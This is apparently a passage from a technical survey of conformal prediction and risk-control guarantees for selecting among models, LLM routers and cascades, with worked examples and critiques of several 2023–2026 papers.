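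Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound for uncorrected selection also survives a change of rule. Its proof uses the largest gap among all K models, so it never matters that the developer selected by width. With 50 models and 1,000 cases, average coverage is at least 84.2% even if an adversary picks the worst model for each calibration sample. They also prove a simultaneous version. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, every one of the K models has coverage of at least

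(1 + 1/n)(1 − α) − √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

For the same example with δ = 0.1, the guarantee is also 84.2%, but it holds for all 50 models simultaneously on at least 90% of calibration samples.

To raise the simultaneous guarantee to 90% coverage, the developer has to use higher cutoffs. With 1,000 cases, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 901st smallest score. The formula above requires the 959th, which makes the intervals about 24% wider if the errors are normally distributed. Applying the exact binomial calculation to each model at failure probability δ/K lowers the cutoff to the 927th smallest score, which makes the intervals about 9% wider than ordinary conformal prediction does. Both methods require independent cases and the same model for every input.

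A list of recommended models does not necessarily offer this protection. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) builds sets of conformal methods to compare their coverage and efficiency over time, but a method in such a set is not guaranteed to keep its coverage after being selected. An adversary could therefore pick a member whose coverage is too low.

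The developer can also avoid choosing a model by combining all K prediction sets. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) describes a majority vote, due to Gasparin and Ramdas, that keeps every answer found in more than half of the sets. If each set misses the truth with probability at most α, the average share of sets that miss it is at most α, so the probability that at least half of them miss it is at most 2α. To guarantee 90% coverage, the developer would therefore need to build each set for 95% coverage. The guarantee is again an average over calibration samples, but an adversary has no model to choose.

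## Choosing a candidate separately for each input

Most of the guarantees so far cover choosing one candidate and using it for every input. A router instead chooses a candidate for each request. The candidates are then called *routes*, the different ways the system could handle the request. A router that switches between routes can err far more often than any single route would if it were used for every request.

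### The largest risk and the expected largest loss

Write Lₖ for the loss of route k on one case and Rₖ for its risk. A chooser who wants the system to fail, and knows how each route will do, takes the route with the largest loss on every case. The resulting risk is the average of that largest loss, E[max Lₖ], and it lies between two limits:

max Rₖ ≤ E[max Lₖ] ≤ min(1, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K)

The left-hand inequality holds because the largest loss on a case is at least the loss of any one route, and averaging over cases preserves this. The right-hand inequality holds because no loss exceeds 1 and losses are never negative, so the largest loss is at most the sum of the losses.

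Suppose ten routes each fail on 5% of inputs. The chooser's error rate then depends entirely on how the failures overlap:

| How the failures of the ten routes overlap | Chooser's error rate |
|---|---|
| All ten fail on the same inputs | 5% |
| All ten fail together on 2% of inputs, and their other failures are independent | 28% |
| All failures are independent | 40% |
| No two routes fail on the same input | 50% |

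In the last row, the system errs on half of its requests, even though a developer could have correctly certified all ten routes at a 5% limit.

Pairwise correlations between the routes' errors are not enough to tell these cases apart. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together or how often at least one fails. Suppose three models each err on half of all inputs, and any two err independently. At least one model fails on 75% of inputs if the number that fail is always zero or two, but on every input if that number is always one or three.

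Real models fall between the extremes. Chen tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. The best model failed on 16.4% of them, and all 67 failed on 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if both are accurate. That statistic leaves out the questions on which only one of them fails, which are the ones that give a hostile chooser an advantage. The developer therefore has to run all the routes on the same cases and count how often at least one fails.

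### What the chooser knows about the answer

A chooser can reach E[max Lₖ] only by knowing which routes will fail on the case at hand. Someone who sees the input x but not the right answer can do no better than compare the routes' average losses on inputs like x. Write rₖ(x) for that average. The highest risk such a chooser can reach is E[max rₖ(X)], and

max Rₖ ≤ E[max rₖ(X)] ≤ E[max Lₖ]

Shihab and colleagues prove the mirror image of this ordering for a router that tries to maximise accuracy. In terms of loss, the first two quantities are equal when one route is the worst on every input. The last two are equal when the input alone is enough to identify a route whose loss will be the largest.

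Suppose one candidate always predicts heads on a fair coin toss and another always predicts tails, so each is wrong half the time. Any rule that chooses between them before the toss also has an expected error rate of 50%, but a rule that uses the result can pick the wrong candidate every time.

The ten routes with non-overlapping failures can also produce either result. If each route fails on a different subject, such as tax law or organic chemistry, a chooser can reach a 50% error rate just by reading the request. If which route fails is random, reading the request doesn't help and the error rate stays at 5%.

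Experiments with helpful routers suggest that the text of a request reveals little about which model will fail on it. The best router in Shihab and colleagues' study recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the accuracy that a perfect router would gain over the best single model. Chen's simplest learned router recovered about 9%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Chen also asked a language model to route requests using a description of every candidate's strengths, and the language model sent them all to the best single candidate. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that more training data, larger text encoders and fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 percentage points on average. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, also finds that routers fall far short of a perfect one.

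Part of that gap may be due to chance, because language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and picking the best recorded answer for each question rewards luck as well as skill. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) compared five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their random training seed. Choosing perfectly among them appeared to gain 0.113, but redistributing the responses among the versions reproduced 0.096 of this. In a control experiment where the models differed predictably, a router recovered about half of the gap.

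These results are a poor basis for a guarantee against an adversary, because none of the studies trained a router to look for failures. An adversary may also already know the answer to a request, or have tried the request on every route. If the input determines both the routes' outputs and the right answer, rₖ(x) equals Lₖ, and a chooser who sees only the input can in principle reach E[max Lₖ]. The safe quantity to certify is therefore this expected largest loss.

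### Calibrating the worst loss on each case

The developer can certify that quantity directly. On each calibration case, run all K routes and record only the largest of their losses. This gives one number between 0 and 1 per case, so the bound for a single fixed predictor applies. With independent cases and probability at least 1 − δ,

E[max Lₖ] ≤ (average of the recorded largest losses) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

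The bound covers any way of choosing a candidate for each input. It holds even if the chooser has seen the calibration sample and knows the right answers, because no choice can produce a loss above the largest candidate loss on that input. The margin does not grow with the number of candidates, K, because the developer estimates only one average, that of the largest loss on each input.

In the example with ten routes, if the measured rates match the true ones, the certified limit with 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1 is 8.4% when all failures coincide, 43.5% when they are independent and 53.4% when they never overlap. Adding up ten simultaneous bounds of 9.8% each would give a much looser limit of 98%, however much the failures overlap.

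Protecting against a hostile chooser raises the limit, and a larger sample can remove only the margin. If the routes fail on different inputs, the certificate will be close to 50% because a hostile chooser can reach a 50% failure rate. Calibration also requires K answers per case, one from each route, so ten routes and 1,000 cases require 10,000 model runs.

A developer who finds the limit too high can remove routes. If the choice of which to remove depends on the calibration results, each subset of routes becomes a separate candidate. Ten routes form 1,023 non-empty subsets, and a union bound over all of them raises the margin from 0.034 to 0.068. The developer can then keep any subset whose bound is low enough. Removing routes can only lower the expected largest loss, but the remaining routes have to handle all the requests.

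### Taking the largest conformal score

A similar approach works for conformal prediction sets. To make the guarantee hold for any choice among K sets, the method gives each calibration case the largest of its K scores and computes the usual cutoff q̂ from these maxima. Every model then uses the same q̂. By the usual rank argument, the new case's largest score is at or below q̂ with probability at least 1 − α. When this happens, all K sets contain the true outcome, so whichever set is chosen does too. Exchangeability is enough for this guarantee, which again holds on average over calibration samples.

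A developer who controls the output can return the intersection of these sets instead of the smallest one. All the sets contain the truth simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, so their intersection does too, and it is never larger than the smallest set.

The largest score is a poor summary if the models' scores have different scales. If model A's scores are usually near 1 and model B's are near 10, B determines the cutoff and A's sets become about ten times too wide. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Rank*, avoid this by comparing ranks:

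1. Replace each calibration score by its rank among the same model's n scores.
2. For each case, keep its highest rank across the models.
3. Let t be the k-th smallest of these highest ranks, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. Use each model's t-th smallest score as its cutoff.

Their experiments involved several quantities to predict rather than several models, but all the intervals still had to contain their true values at once, with a target of 90%. The last three columns give the average interval width as a multiple of the uncorrected width.

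| Dataset | Intervals per case | Joint coverage, uncorrected | Bonferroni | Largest score | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website traffic | 3 | 83% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| River flow | 8 | 50% | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Product prices | 16 | 50% | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All three corrections reached at least 90% joint coverage. The rank-based correction gave the narrowest intervals, but they were still 1.7 to 3.2 times as wide as uncorrected ones. Models that predict the same quantity may make more similar errors than models that predict different quantities, in which case the correction would widen the intervals less.

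Timans and colleagues state that the rank method preserves the conformal guarantee, but the guarantee can fail badly in small samples. Suppose 20 models have independent scores and there are 100 calibration cases. The method cannot set a model's cutoff above its largest calibration score, and a new case has an 18% chance of exceeding that score for at least one model. In their simulations, uncorrelated scores required roughly 100 calibration cases per model. The developer can make the guarantee exact by using rank t + 1 in the last step, with an infinite cutoff if t = n. This works because adding the new case to the sample raises the rank of any calibration case by at most one.

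### A maximum score for LoRA experts

*Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a maximum score for a router inside a single language model. The model has several *LoRA experts*, small trained additions that adjust a frozen network. For each input, the router orders the experts and decides how many to run. A small predictor estimates the remaining risk at each possible stopping point. This risk measures how far the output is from what all the experts together would give, and it can include any extra loss on the labelled answer.

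On each calibration case, Saliencro and colleagues compute how far the true remaining risk exceeds its estimate at every stopping point and keep the largest excess, or zero if there is none. They then add the conformal cutoff q̂ of these maxima to every estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the raised estimates are valid upper limits at all stopping points of a new case simultaneously. The router can therefore use these limits to choose where to stop, with no further correction for the number of choices. Saliencro and colleagues acknowledge that this is more conservative than calibrating each stopping point separately.

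The certificate limits the remaining risk, but it does not show that running another expert was worthwhile. The router allocates compute where the upper limit falls most per unit of compute. Every limit includes the same q̂, which cancels when one limit is subtracted from another, so the "certified" improvement is just the predicted one. The true improvement could be smaller, because the difference between two upper limits is not a lower limit on it.

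The construction is more informative than the reported results. The paper describes much of its evaluation as planned work, and its tables give two different accuracies, 81.5% and 81.1%, for the same method on the PIQA benchmark. The proof requires exchangeable cases, so it does not cover an adversary who alters the inputs.

### Choosing at random, with limits on the probabilities

Calibrating the maximum gives a guarantee that holds however the candidate is chosen, which is more than a developer needs when the system itself makes the choice. In *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) study how a system with K conformal sets for each input can return a small one. They choose the set at random and limit how strongly the selection probabilities can depend on the sets.

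Before seeing the input, the developer fixes a probability bᵢ for each set. After seeing the sizes of the K sets, the system picks set i with probability pᵢ, subject to

pᵢ ≤ e^η · bᵢ + sᵢ, where the sᵢ are non-negative and add up to at most τ

A selection rule that satisfies this for all possible sizes is (η, τ)-*stable*. If each set misses the truth with probability at most α, the selected set misses it with probability at most

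αe^η + τ

This bound extends the earlier one for an adversary who can multiply each candidate's probability by at most c. e^η replaces c, and the sᵢ can add at most τ to the probability of a miss. The system must draw the set using randomness unrelated to the answer.

Within these limits, the MinSE (minimum stable expectation) rule chooses the probabilities that minimize the average set size. If τ = 0 and every bᵢ is 1/K, no set can have a probability above e^η/K. MinSE assigns this maximum to the smallest set, then to the next smallest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the result for ten sets when the selected set must have 90% coverage.

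| e^η | What MinSE does with ten sets | Coverage each set needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks any of the ten with equal probability | 90% |
| 2 | Picks one of the five smallest | 95% |
| 5 | Picks one of the two smallest | 98% |
| 10 | Always picks the smallest | 99% |

The last row is the Bonferroni correction. A larger e^η gives the system more freedom to choose small sets, but all the sets have to be larger to begin with.

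Earlier stable rules, which came from research on data privacy, favor small sets less strongly than MinSE does under the same stability limit. One of them selects each set with a probability that falls exponentially with the set's size. Suppose one of ten sets has size 0, the other nine have size 1, and the rule may at most double the probability of a miss. The exponential rule then picks the small set 13.6% of the time, while MinSE picks it 20% of the time. Hegazy and colleagues prove that for any stable rule, the probabilities bᵢ can be chosen so that MinSE's average set size is at least as small.

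AdaMinSE picks η and τ separately for each input, keeping αe^η + τ at or below the target. Its proof treats η and τ as fixed, but the rule chooses them after seeing the set sizes, so the guarantee can fail. Suppose there are 100 sets. On 8.16% of inputs, a random half of them are empty, and on all other inputs, only one random set is empty. The remaining sets contain every possible answer, so each set misses the truth 5% of the time. With a target miss rate of 10%, AdaMinSE misses the truth 13.7% of the time. MinSE avoids this problem because it fixes η and τ in advance.

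### K predictors that each miss with probability 1/K

Hegazy and colleagues use an extreme example to show that their bound cannot be improved in general. For each input, one of K predictors, chosen uniformly at random, returns an empty set, and the others return the set of all possible answers. Each predictor therefore misses the truth with probability 1/K, so with 20 predictors, each has 95% coverage.

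A system that always picks the smallest set will always pick the empty one, so its coverage is zero. Its error rate is then 100%, which equals the upper limit in the first inequality of this section, 20 times 5%. The system can reach this limit without access to the right answer, because the size of the set shows which predictor has failed.

With equal bᵢ, MinSE gives the empty set the largest probability it can, e^η/K + τ. Only the empty set misses the truth, so this is also the probability of a miss, and it equals the bound exactly. With 20 predictors, e^η = 2 and τ = 0, the system misses 10% of the time instead of always.

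The example is artificial because exactly one predictor fails on each input. Hegazy and colleagues therefore also consider predictors that fail independently, each returning an empty set with probability α and the full set otherwise. With ten such predictors and α = 5%, always picking the smallest set misses the truth 40% of the time. In their simulations, MinSE's miss rate came very close to its bound as the number of predictors grew. So the larger initial sets are necessary in general, even when the predictors fail independently.

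### Experiments with stable selection

Choosing separately for each input is most useful when different models are good at different inputs. In a simulation by Hegazy and colleagues, the true value is |x| plus noise, and the two models predict x and −x, so the first is accurate for positive x and the second for negative x. Using either model alone gave sets about 30% wider than selecting the smaller of the two sets for each input, at the same coverage. With two sets and e^η = 2, this selection method was equivalent to the Bonferroni correction.

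The main experiments used simulated data and three real datasets, on abalone shells, California house prices and bicycle rentals. To create models with different strengths, the researchers divided the inputs into five clusters and trained each model on only part of the data. The target coverage was 90%. They compared their methods with ones that use the whole calibration sample to choose a model, including those of Yang and Kuchibhotla and of Liang and colleagues.

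MinSE and AdaMinSE covered more than 90% of cases, so their sets were larger than necessary. They still produced smaller sets than the existing methods on the simulated data and were competitive on the abalone and housing data, but their sets were larger on the bicycle data. When the researchers trained all the models on the same kind of data, both methods did worse than choosing the best model overall with a valid correction. In that setting, one model is often best for most inputs, so switching between models gains little.

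A third method, which adds a recalibration step, gave the smallest sets in all the main experiments, with coverage close to 90%. It has three steps:

1. Use separate data to estimate how large each model's sets will be, and let a selection rule based on these estimates pick a model for each input.
2. For each calibration case, apply the same rule and record the rank of the case's score among the chosen model's scores.
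3. Take the usual conformal cutoff of these ranks, and use the score at that rank for whichever model the rule picks on a new input.

This treats the selection rule and all the models as a single predictor, so the individual sets don't need to be enlarged by e^η. As with the rank method of Timans and colleagues, the published proof does not account for how adding the new case can raise a calibration case's rank by one. With 99 calibration cases and many independent models picked at random, coverage is about 89.6% instead of 90%. As before, using the next rank up makes the guarantee exact.

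Hegazy and colleagues also tested a version for data that arrive over time, using ten forecasters that changed their underlying model every 50 steps. They compared it with an existing method that weights the forecasters by past performance without using the current input. On electricity prices, the new version cut the average interval length from 0.69 to 0.32, with nearly the same miss rate (9.6% compared with 9.4%). On a simulated time series, it cut the length only from 4.40 to 4.23, a difference small enough to be chance. They designed the test to reward rapid switching and tuned their method to match the other's coverage, so the large gain on electricity prices shows what is possible under favourable conditions.

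### Who makes the random draw

The idea of using stability to correct for selection comes from *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2020). Zrnic and Jordan add random noise when selecting, for example, the most effective of several treatments, which lets them report a narrower confidence interval for its effect. The interval is narrower only because the selection procedure is known, as is also true of the locally simultaneous method that Zrnic later developed with Fithian.

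For stable selection among conformal sets, the developer must both know and control the selection procedure. Suppose there are 20 sets with 98% coverage each, and the developer uses MinSE with e^η = 5 and τ = 0. The system picks one of the four smallest sets, each with probability 25%, and misses the truth at most 10% of the time. An adversary who can pick a set directly is not bound by the 25% limit and can raise the miss rate to 40% if no two sets miss on the same input.

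An adversary could feed false set sizes into MinSE without raising the miss rate above 10%, because the proof allows any measure of how desirable a set is. But the guarantee requires that the adversary not control the random draw. For example, someone who can submit the same request repeatedly and keep the result they prefer has a 94% chance of getting a particular one of the four sets within ten attempts.

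The developer can prevent repeated draws by replacing the random choice with a weighted majority vote, which keeps every answer that appears in sets whose selection probabilities add up to at least one half. As with the unweighted vote, this doubles the bound on the miss rate, to 2(αe^η + τ), so the same 90% guarantee requires sets with 99% coverage rather than 98%. If the adversary can pick any of the 20 original sets directly, stability offers no advantage over Bonferroni. Each set then needs 99.5% coverage, unless the developer calibrates the largest score to take advantage of overlapping failures.

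## Certifying a router or cascade as a whole

A developer who controls the routing rule can certify the router and its models as a single predictor instead of guarding against every possible choice of model, because a fixed rule gives each request one answer. If r(x) is the route the rule picks for input x, the system's risk is the average loss of route r(X) over the population of requests. The bound for one fixed predictor then applies, and its margin does not depend on how many models the router uses. Calibrating a router also takes only one model run per calibration case, whereas calibrating the largest loss over ten routes takes ten.

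If ten routes each fail on a different 5% of inputs, a router that chooses among them can have any error rate from 0% to 50%, depending on how well its routing rule avoids the failures. A certificate for the whole system shows where a particular router falls in that range.

The developer certifies a complete policy, which includes the routing rule, its thresholds, the models and what happens when no answer is good enough. To choose among several such policies, the developer can test them all with Holm's procedure.

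### Why certificates for the parts do not add up

A model's certificate covers the population of all requests, but a router sends the model only some of them. Suppose a model errs on 5% of all requests and the router sends it the hardest tenth. If all the model's errors fall in that tenth, it is wrong on half of the requests it receives, even though its certificate is still correct.

The gap also appears when every stage of a system has to be right. *PASC* (2026) considers software that finds names in a text, links each name to a database entry and assigns the entry a type. If a developer calibrates the three stages separately, each to miss at most 5% of cases, the certificates together guarantee only that the whole output is right in at least 85% of cases.

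*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses the size of a conformal prediction set to decide when a cascade should stop. Each model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times, and an answer's score is 1 minus the share of samples in which it appears. If a model gives answer A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.75. With a calibrated cutoff of 0.5, the set contains only A, so the cascade accepts it. With a cutoff of 0.8, the set contains A and B, so the question goes to the next model.

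If each of K models has sets that miss the truth with probability at most α, the cascade accepts a wrong answer with probability at most Kα. Dou and colleagues show that this bound falls to α if each model's sets keep their coverage on the questions where the cascade stops at that model. But calibration does not guarantee this condition. Suppose the first of two models returns a single wrong answer on 5% of questions and two possible answers, one of them right, on all the others. Its sets cover the truth 95% of the time, yet whenever it returns a single answer, that answer is wrong. If the second model returns a single wrong answer on a different 5%, the cascade accepts a wrong answer on 10% of questions, which equals Kα.

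Calibrating the wrong event can leave a cascade with no guarantee. *RouteNLP* (2026) sets each stage's uncertainty cutoff at a high quantile of the scores of correctly handled examples, and states that a stage will then accept a bad answer on at most 5% of requests. But this cutoff limits how often a stage sends a request onward when its own answer was good, not how often it accepts a bad answer. If half of a model's answers are bad and their uncertainty scores have the same distribution as those of the good ones, the stage accepts a bad answer on about 47.5% of requests.

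### A cutoff that decides which group it is graded on

A developer may want a guarantee for each group of cases as well as for the system overall. This is harder when the system determines each case's group. Baghi studies systems that can acquire further inputs before they answer or decline. In these systems, a case's group is its *end state*, the set of inputs the system has when it stops.

If the grouping rule ignores the calibration results, the developer can calibrate within each group as usual. Baghi's counterexample shows what can happen when the rule uses them:

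1. Draw all scores independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute the usual conformal cutoff τ from the calibration sample.
2. Send a new case to group S if its score is above τ.
3. Within S, form the prediction set from the answers whose scores are at or below τ.

Every case in S has a true answer that scores above τ, so its prediction set does not contain that answer, and coverage in S is zero. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, about 10% of cases enter S, so coverage over all cases can still be 90%.

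Real systems can have a milder form of this problem. On CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of speech clips with text, audio and video, Baghi used the calibrated cutoff to decide when to stop acquiring inputs. Overall coverage was 88.8%, compared with 90.1% when the stopping rule did not depend on the cutoff. In synthetic data, some cases made the model confidently wrong while inputs were missing. Coverage fell to 84% when these were a tenth of all cases, and to 45% when they were half.

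### Certifying pairs of policy and end state

Baghi's method, RouteCert, can avoid the circularity by never letting the stopping rule read a calibrated number. It also has a version that lets the developer use the calibration results to choose the policy, including where it stops:

1. Before looking at the certification sample, write down a family of complete policies. Each one specifies which inputs to acquire, when to stop and when to answer.
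2. Run every policy on every certification case. For each pair of policy and end state, count the answered cases and the errors among them.
3. Test all the pairs with a procedure that controls the FWER at δ. The null hypothesis for a pair is that the policy's error rate on the cases it answers in that end state is above α.
4. Choose any policy, for any reason. Let it answer in the end states certified for it, and make it decline in the others.

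With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified pair has an error rate of at most α. The counterexample no longer applies, because each test concerns a policy whose groups were fixed in advance. For example, three policies might answer once their confidence reaches 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively. If a case has confidence 0.72 after one acquisition, the first two policies answer it and the third continues. All three policies are fixed before the developer sees any results, and the developer uses the results only to choose among them.

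The amount of data the method needs depends on the number of pairs. With 20 policies, eight end states and α = δ = 0.1, certifying the first pair with Holm's procedure takes at least 71 error-free answers in one end state, compared with 22 for a single test. If the developer tests the policies within each end state in a fixed order, 42 are enough, because δ is then divided only among the end states. With α = 0.05, Holm's procedure needs 144, a single test 45 and the fixed order 86.

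Baghi compared ways of certifying a stopping cutoff on 50 random splits of CMU-MOSEI. When each cutoff had to pass only its own test, some group exceeded the 10% limit in 12% of the splits. With simultaneous certification, no group exceeded the limit in any split. A family with a separate cutoff for each group, tested in a fixed order, answered 93.8% of cases. On MHEALTH, a wearable-sensor dataset with only about 25 certification cases per group, the same approach answered 36.3% of cases, while Holm's procedure answered 3.3%.

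### The electrocardiogram test

Baghi also tested the method on PTB-XL, a public collection of electrocardiograms. The system predicted whether a cardiologist had labeled the recording as myocardial infarction (heart attack). It began with one lead, could add a second, and could then move to a set of eight. At each stage it answered if its confidence was above a cutoff, and it declined to answer if its confidence was still too low after the last stage.

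Holm's procedure tested nine pairs on 1,942 patients, with α = δ = 0.1. All three end states of the adaptive policy passed. Policies that answered for every patient at a fixed stage all failed, with error rates from 11.5% to 19.2%. A policy that used all eight leads for everyone but kept the confidence cutoff also passed. It answered for 63% of these patients, while the adaptive policy answered for 71%.

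On 1,904 new patients, the adaptive policy gave an answer for 71.2%, and its answer differed from the cardiologist's label for 7.4% of those. Its cost was 48.8% of the cost of acquiring every lead for every patient, on a scale that Baghi chose for the study. The original recordings contained all the leads, so the test only simulated acquiring them.

The 7.4% average conceals a serious weakness:

| Patients | Answered | Correct, among those answered |
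|---|---|---|
| With an infarction label | 53.5% | 65.8% |
| Without one | 76.7% | 98.5% |

About a third of the answered infarction cases were wrong. The rates imply that roughly 83 of the 100 wrong answers were missed infarctions. This is consistent with the certificate, which covers each end state rather than each disease. A hospital that needs a limit on missed infarctions would have to certify that error rate separately.

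### One cutoff for all groups, or a certificate for each

A single cutoff calibrated on all groups together limits only their average error rate, weighted by how many cases the system answers in each. A low error rate in an easy group can therefore offset a high one in a hard group. Baghi measured this effect on three datasets with some inputs hidden, using an error limit of 10%. Each entry gives the share of cases answered, followed by the highest error rate in any group.

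| Dataset | Groups pooled | Each group certified alone | All groups certified at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 34.2%, 14.5% | 35.0%, 3.4% | 30.5%, 2.4% |
| IEMOCAP (acted conversations) | 18.9%, 6.4% | 20.3%, 0.4% | 18.8%, 0.0% |
| MHEALTH | 37.4%, 12.3% | 36.2%, 0.9% | 1.4%, 0.2% |

On CMU-MOSEI, certifying each group separately cut the worst error rate from 14.5% to 3.4% without reducing the share of cases answered. The system answered 99% of cases with nothing missing and declined every case without text. Requiring all the groups' guarantees to hold at once reduced the share answered from 35.0% to 30.5%. On MHEALTH, almost nothing could pass certification because each group had few cases.

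The errors in this table are disagreements with a reference model that sees all the inputs, and on CMU-MOSEI that model is right only about half the time. A low error rate therefore means the missing inputs would rarely have changed the answer, not that the answer was correct. When Baghi calibrated against the true labels instead, no group on CMU-MOSEI or IEMOCAP passed, and the system declined every case. On a version of MHEALTH with five sensors, where the reference model was 97% accurate, the system answered 46.7% of cases with a true error rate of 1.0%.

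### Splitting a cascade's risk between its stages

In a cascade, at most one stage accepts each request. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use this to divide the system's risk exactly:

P(the cascade accepts a wrong answer) = Σₖ P(stage k accepts and is wrong)

Each term on the right counts errors as a share of all requests. Suppose a stage accepts ten of 100 requests and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it adds 2 percentage points to the system's risk. The stages' contributions can be added because they share a denominator, but error rates on accepted answers can't be, because each is a share of a different set of requests.

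A user who receives an answer from that stage may care more about the 20%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) certifies this kind of rate by applying the exact binomial bound to the requests that a router sends to a simpler model.

Sun and colleagues split the overall limit α into stage limits α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to α. They choose these limits and the confidence thresholds on separate data, and then run the complete cascade on n new cases for each stage. If stage k accepts m wrong answers among them, it passes when

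(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ αₖ

The developer deploys the cascade only if every stage passes. Let S be the number of cases, among the n test cases and one future case, on which stage k would accept a wrong answer. Whichever case is the future one, the stage can pass only if S is at most αₖ(n + 1), because the added 1 allows for an error on that case. By exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the future one, so the probability that the stage passes and then errs on the future case is at most αₖ. Summing these bounds over the stages shows that the probability that the cascade is deployed and then errs is at most α.

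The guarantee is an average over certification samples, where a run that fails certification counts as zero risk. If only half of the samples lead to deployment, the average risk of the deployed cascades could be as high as 2α.

#### Results with three language models

The experiments tested a cascade of three models, with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters, on 300 questions each from the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The overall limit was 45%. Each entry gives the accuracy, then the cost relative to an uncertified router.

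| System | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, certified stage by stage | 83.3%, 1.29 | 75.3%, 1.11 | 65.0%, 1.11 |
| Cascade, one certificate for the whole | 82.0%, 1.20 | 74.7%, 1.12 | 63.0%, 1.59 |
| Middle model alone | 85.0%, 1.10 | 86.7%, 1.05 | 69.3%, 1.07 |

The cascade certified by stages was more accurate than the one with a single certificate, but by only two to six questions out of 300. Using the middle model for everything was cheaper and more accurate than either cascade on all three benchmarks. A limit of 45% is also very loose, since the smallest model alone errs on 25.3% of the MMLU questions.

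Sun and colleagues tried a range of limits and report 45% because both certified cascades passed at that limit on every benchmark. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover a limit chosen after seeing which ones pass. The stage-by-stage version passed at limits as low as 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag.

Testing each stage separately shows a developer where a failure comes from, but it can reject a cascade that is well within its overall limit. On GSM8K, the corrected stage rates added up to 18.2%, below the overall limit of 25%. The cascade still failed because its third stage had a rate of 3.12%, above its own limit of 3.07%. With 384 cases, one fewer error would have been enough to pass.

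The MMLU results raise a doubt about exchangeability. At the 45% limit, the corrected stage rates on the certification cases added up to 40.6%, but the cascade accepted wrong answers on only 16.7% of the test questions. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large if both samples came from the same population. The test rate was lower here, but a difference in the other direction could have pushed it above the limit.

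### Certifying that a set contains a correct model

A router can also return several models instead of one. Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, calibrate such sets so that they usually contain at least one model with the right answer. The method starts from any router that scores how well each model is likely to do on a question:

1. For each calibration question, find the correct model that the router scored highest. The set includes a correct model only if the cutoff is low enough to admit this one.
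2. Choose the strictest cutoff at which the number of questions without a correct model in the set, plus 1, is at most α(n + 1). With 99 questions and α = 0.1, up to nine misses are allowed.
3. For a new question, call every model that scores at or above the cutoff, and combine their answers by a vote.

Lowering the cutoff can only add models to the set, so the miss rate never rises and conformal risk control applies. The miss rate, averaged over calibration samples, is at most α. If the questions are independent and the scores have no ties, this average is also at least α − 2/(n + 1), so the sets are not much larger than this cutoff rule requires.

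Hao and colleagues tested seven language models on four benchmarks. The best version averaged 62.1% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the best single model and 60.9% for the same router picking one model at a time. It called up to 58.6% fewer models than a vote among all seven.

The guarantee covers the set, not the final answer. If one model in the set is right and three agree on a wrong answer, the vote is wrong but the set still counts as a success. RACER also adds a placeholder to its pool that stands for "no model can answer this". When every model fails, a set that contains the placeholder counts as a success. But the system declines to answer only if the set contains no real models, so if the set contains real models as well as the placeholder, the system can return a wrong answer that still counts as a success.

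*CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) reduces the number of calls by accounting for failures that models share. Suppose that, on 100 questions, model A is right on 80, B on 78 of those 80, and C on only 40, including 15 that A gets wrong. A router that scores each model separately would call A and B, but at least one of them is right on only 80 questions, compared with 95 for A and C. CopRoute orders the models by how many new questions each one adds, uses the router's scores to decide how far down the order to go on each request, and calibrates the stopping cutoff on separate data. On ten datasets with 11 to 500 models, it made a median of 24% fewer calls than a version of RACER at the same certified miss rate. It has no placeholder, and it returns "non-certified" if even the full pool cannot meet the limit on the calibration data.

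### What voids these certificates

Users who override a router can raise the system's error rate. Suppose the router sends the easy 80% of requests to a cheap model that errs on 2% of them, and the rest to a strong model that errs on 5%. The system's error rate is 2.6%. If the cheap model would err on 40% of the hard requests, a user who forces it to handle everything raises the error rate to 9.6%. A user who picks the worst model for each request can raise it further, and only a certificate for the largest loss among the models on each request covers that case. But if users can override the router on at most 1% of requests, they can add at most one percentage point to the risk, because no loss exceeds 1.

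A stage's certified contribution does not protect someone who skips the earlier stages. On HellaSwag, the largest model in Sun and colleagues' cascade had a corrected contribution of 2.3% because it rarely gave the final answer. When it was used on every question, it was wrong 25% of the time. RACER's guarantee offers even less protection against a hostile chooser, because it ensures that one model in the set is right but the chooser can pick another.

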